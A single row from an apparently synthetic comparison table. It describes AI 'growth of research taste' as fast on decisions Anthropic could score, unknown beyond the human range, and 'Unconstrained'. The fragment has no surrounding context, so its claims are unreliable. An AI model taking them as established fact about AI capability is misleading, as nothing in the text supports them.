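| Growth of research taste | Fast on decisions that Anthropic could score, unknown beyond the human range | Unconstrained |
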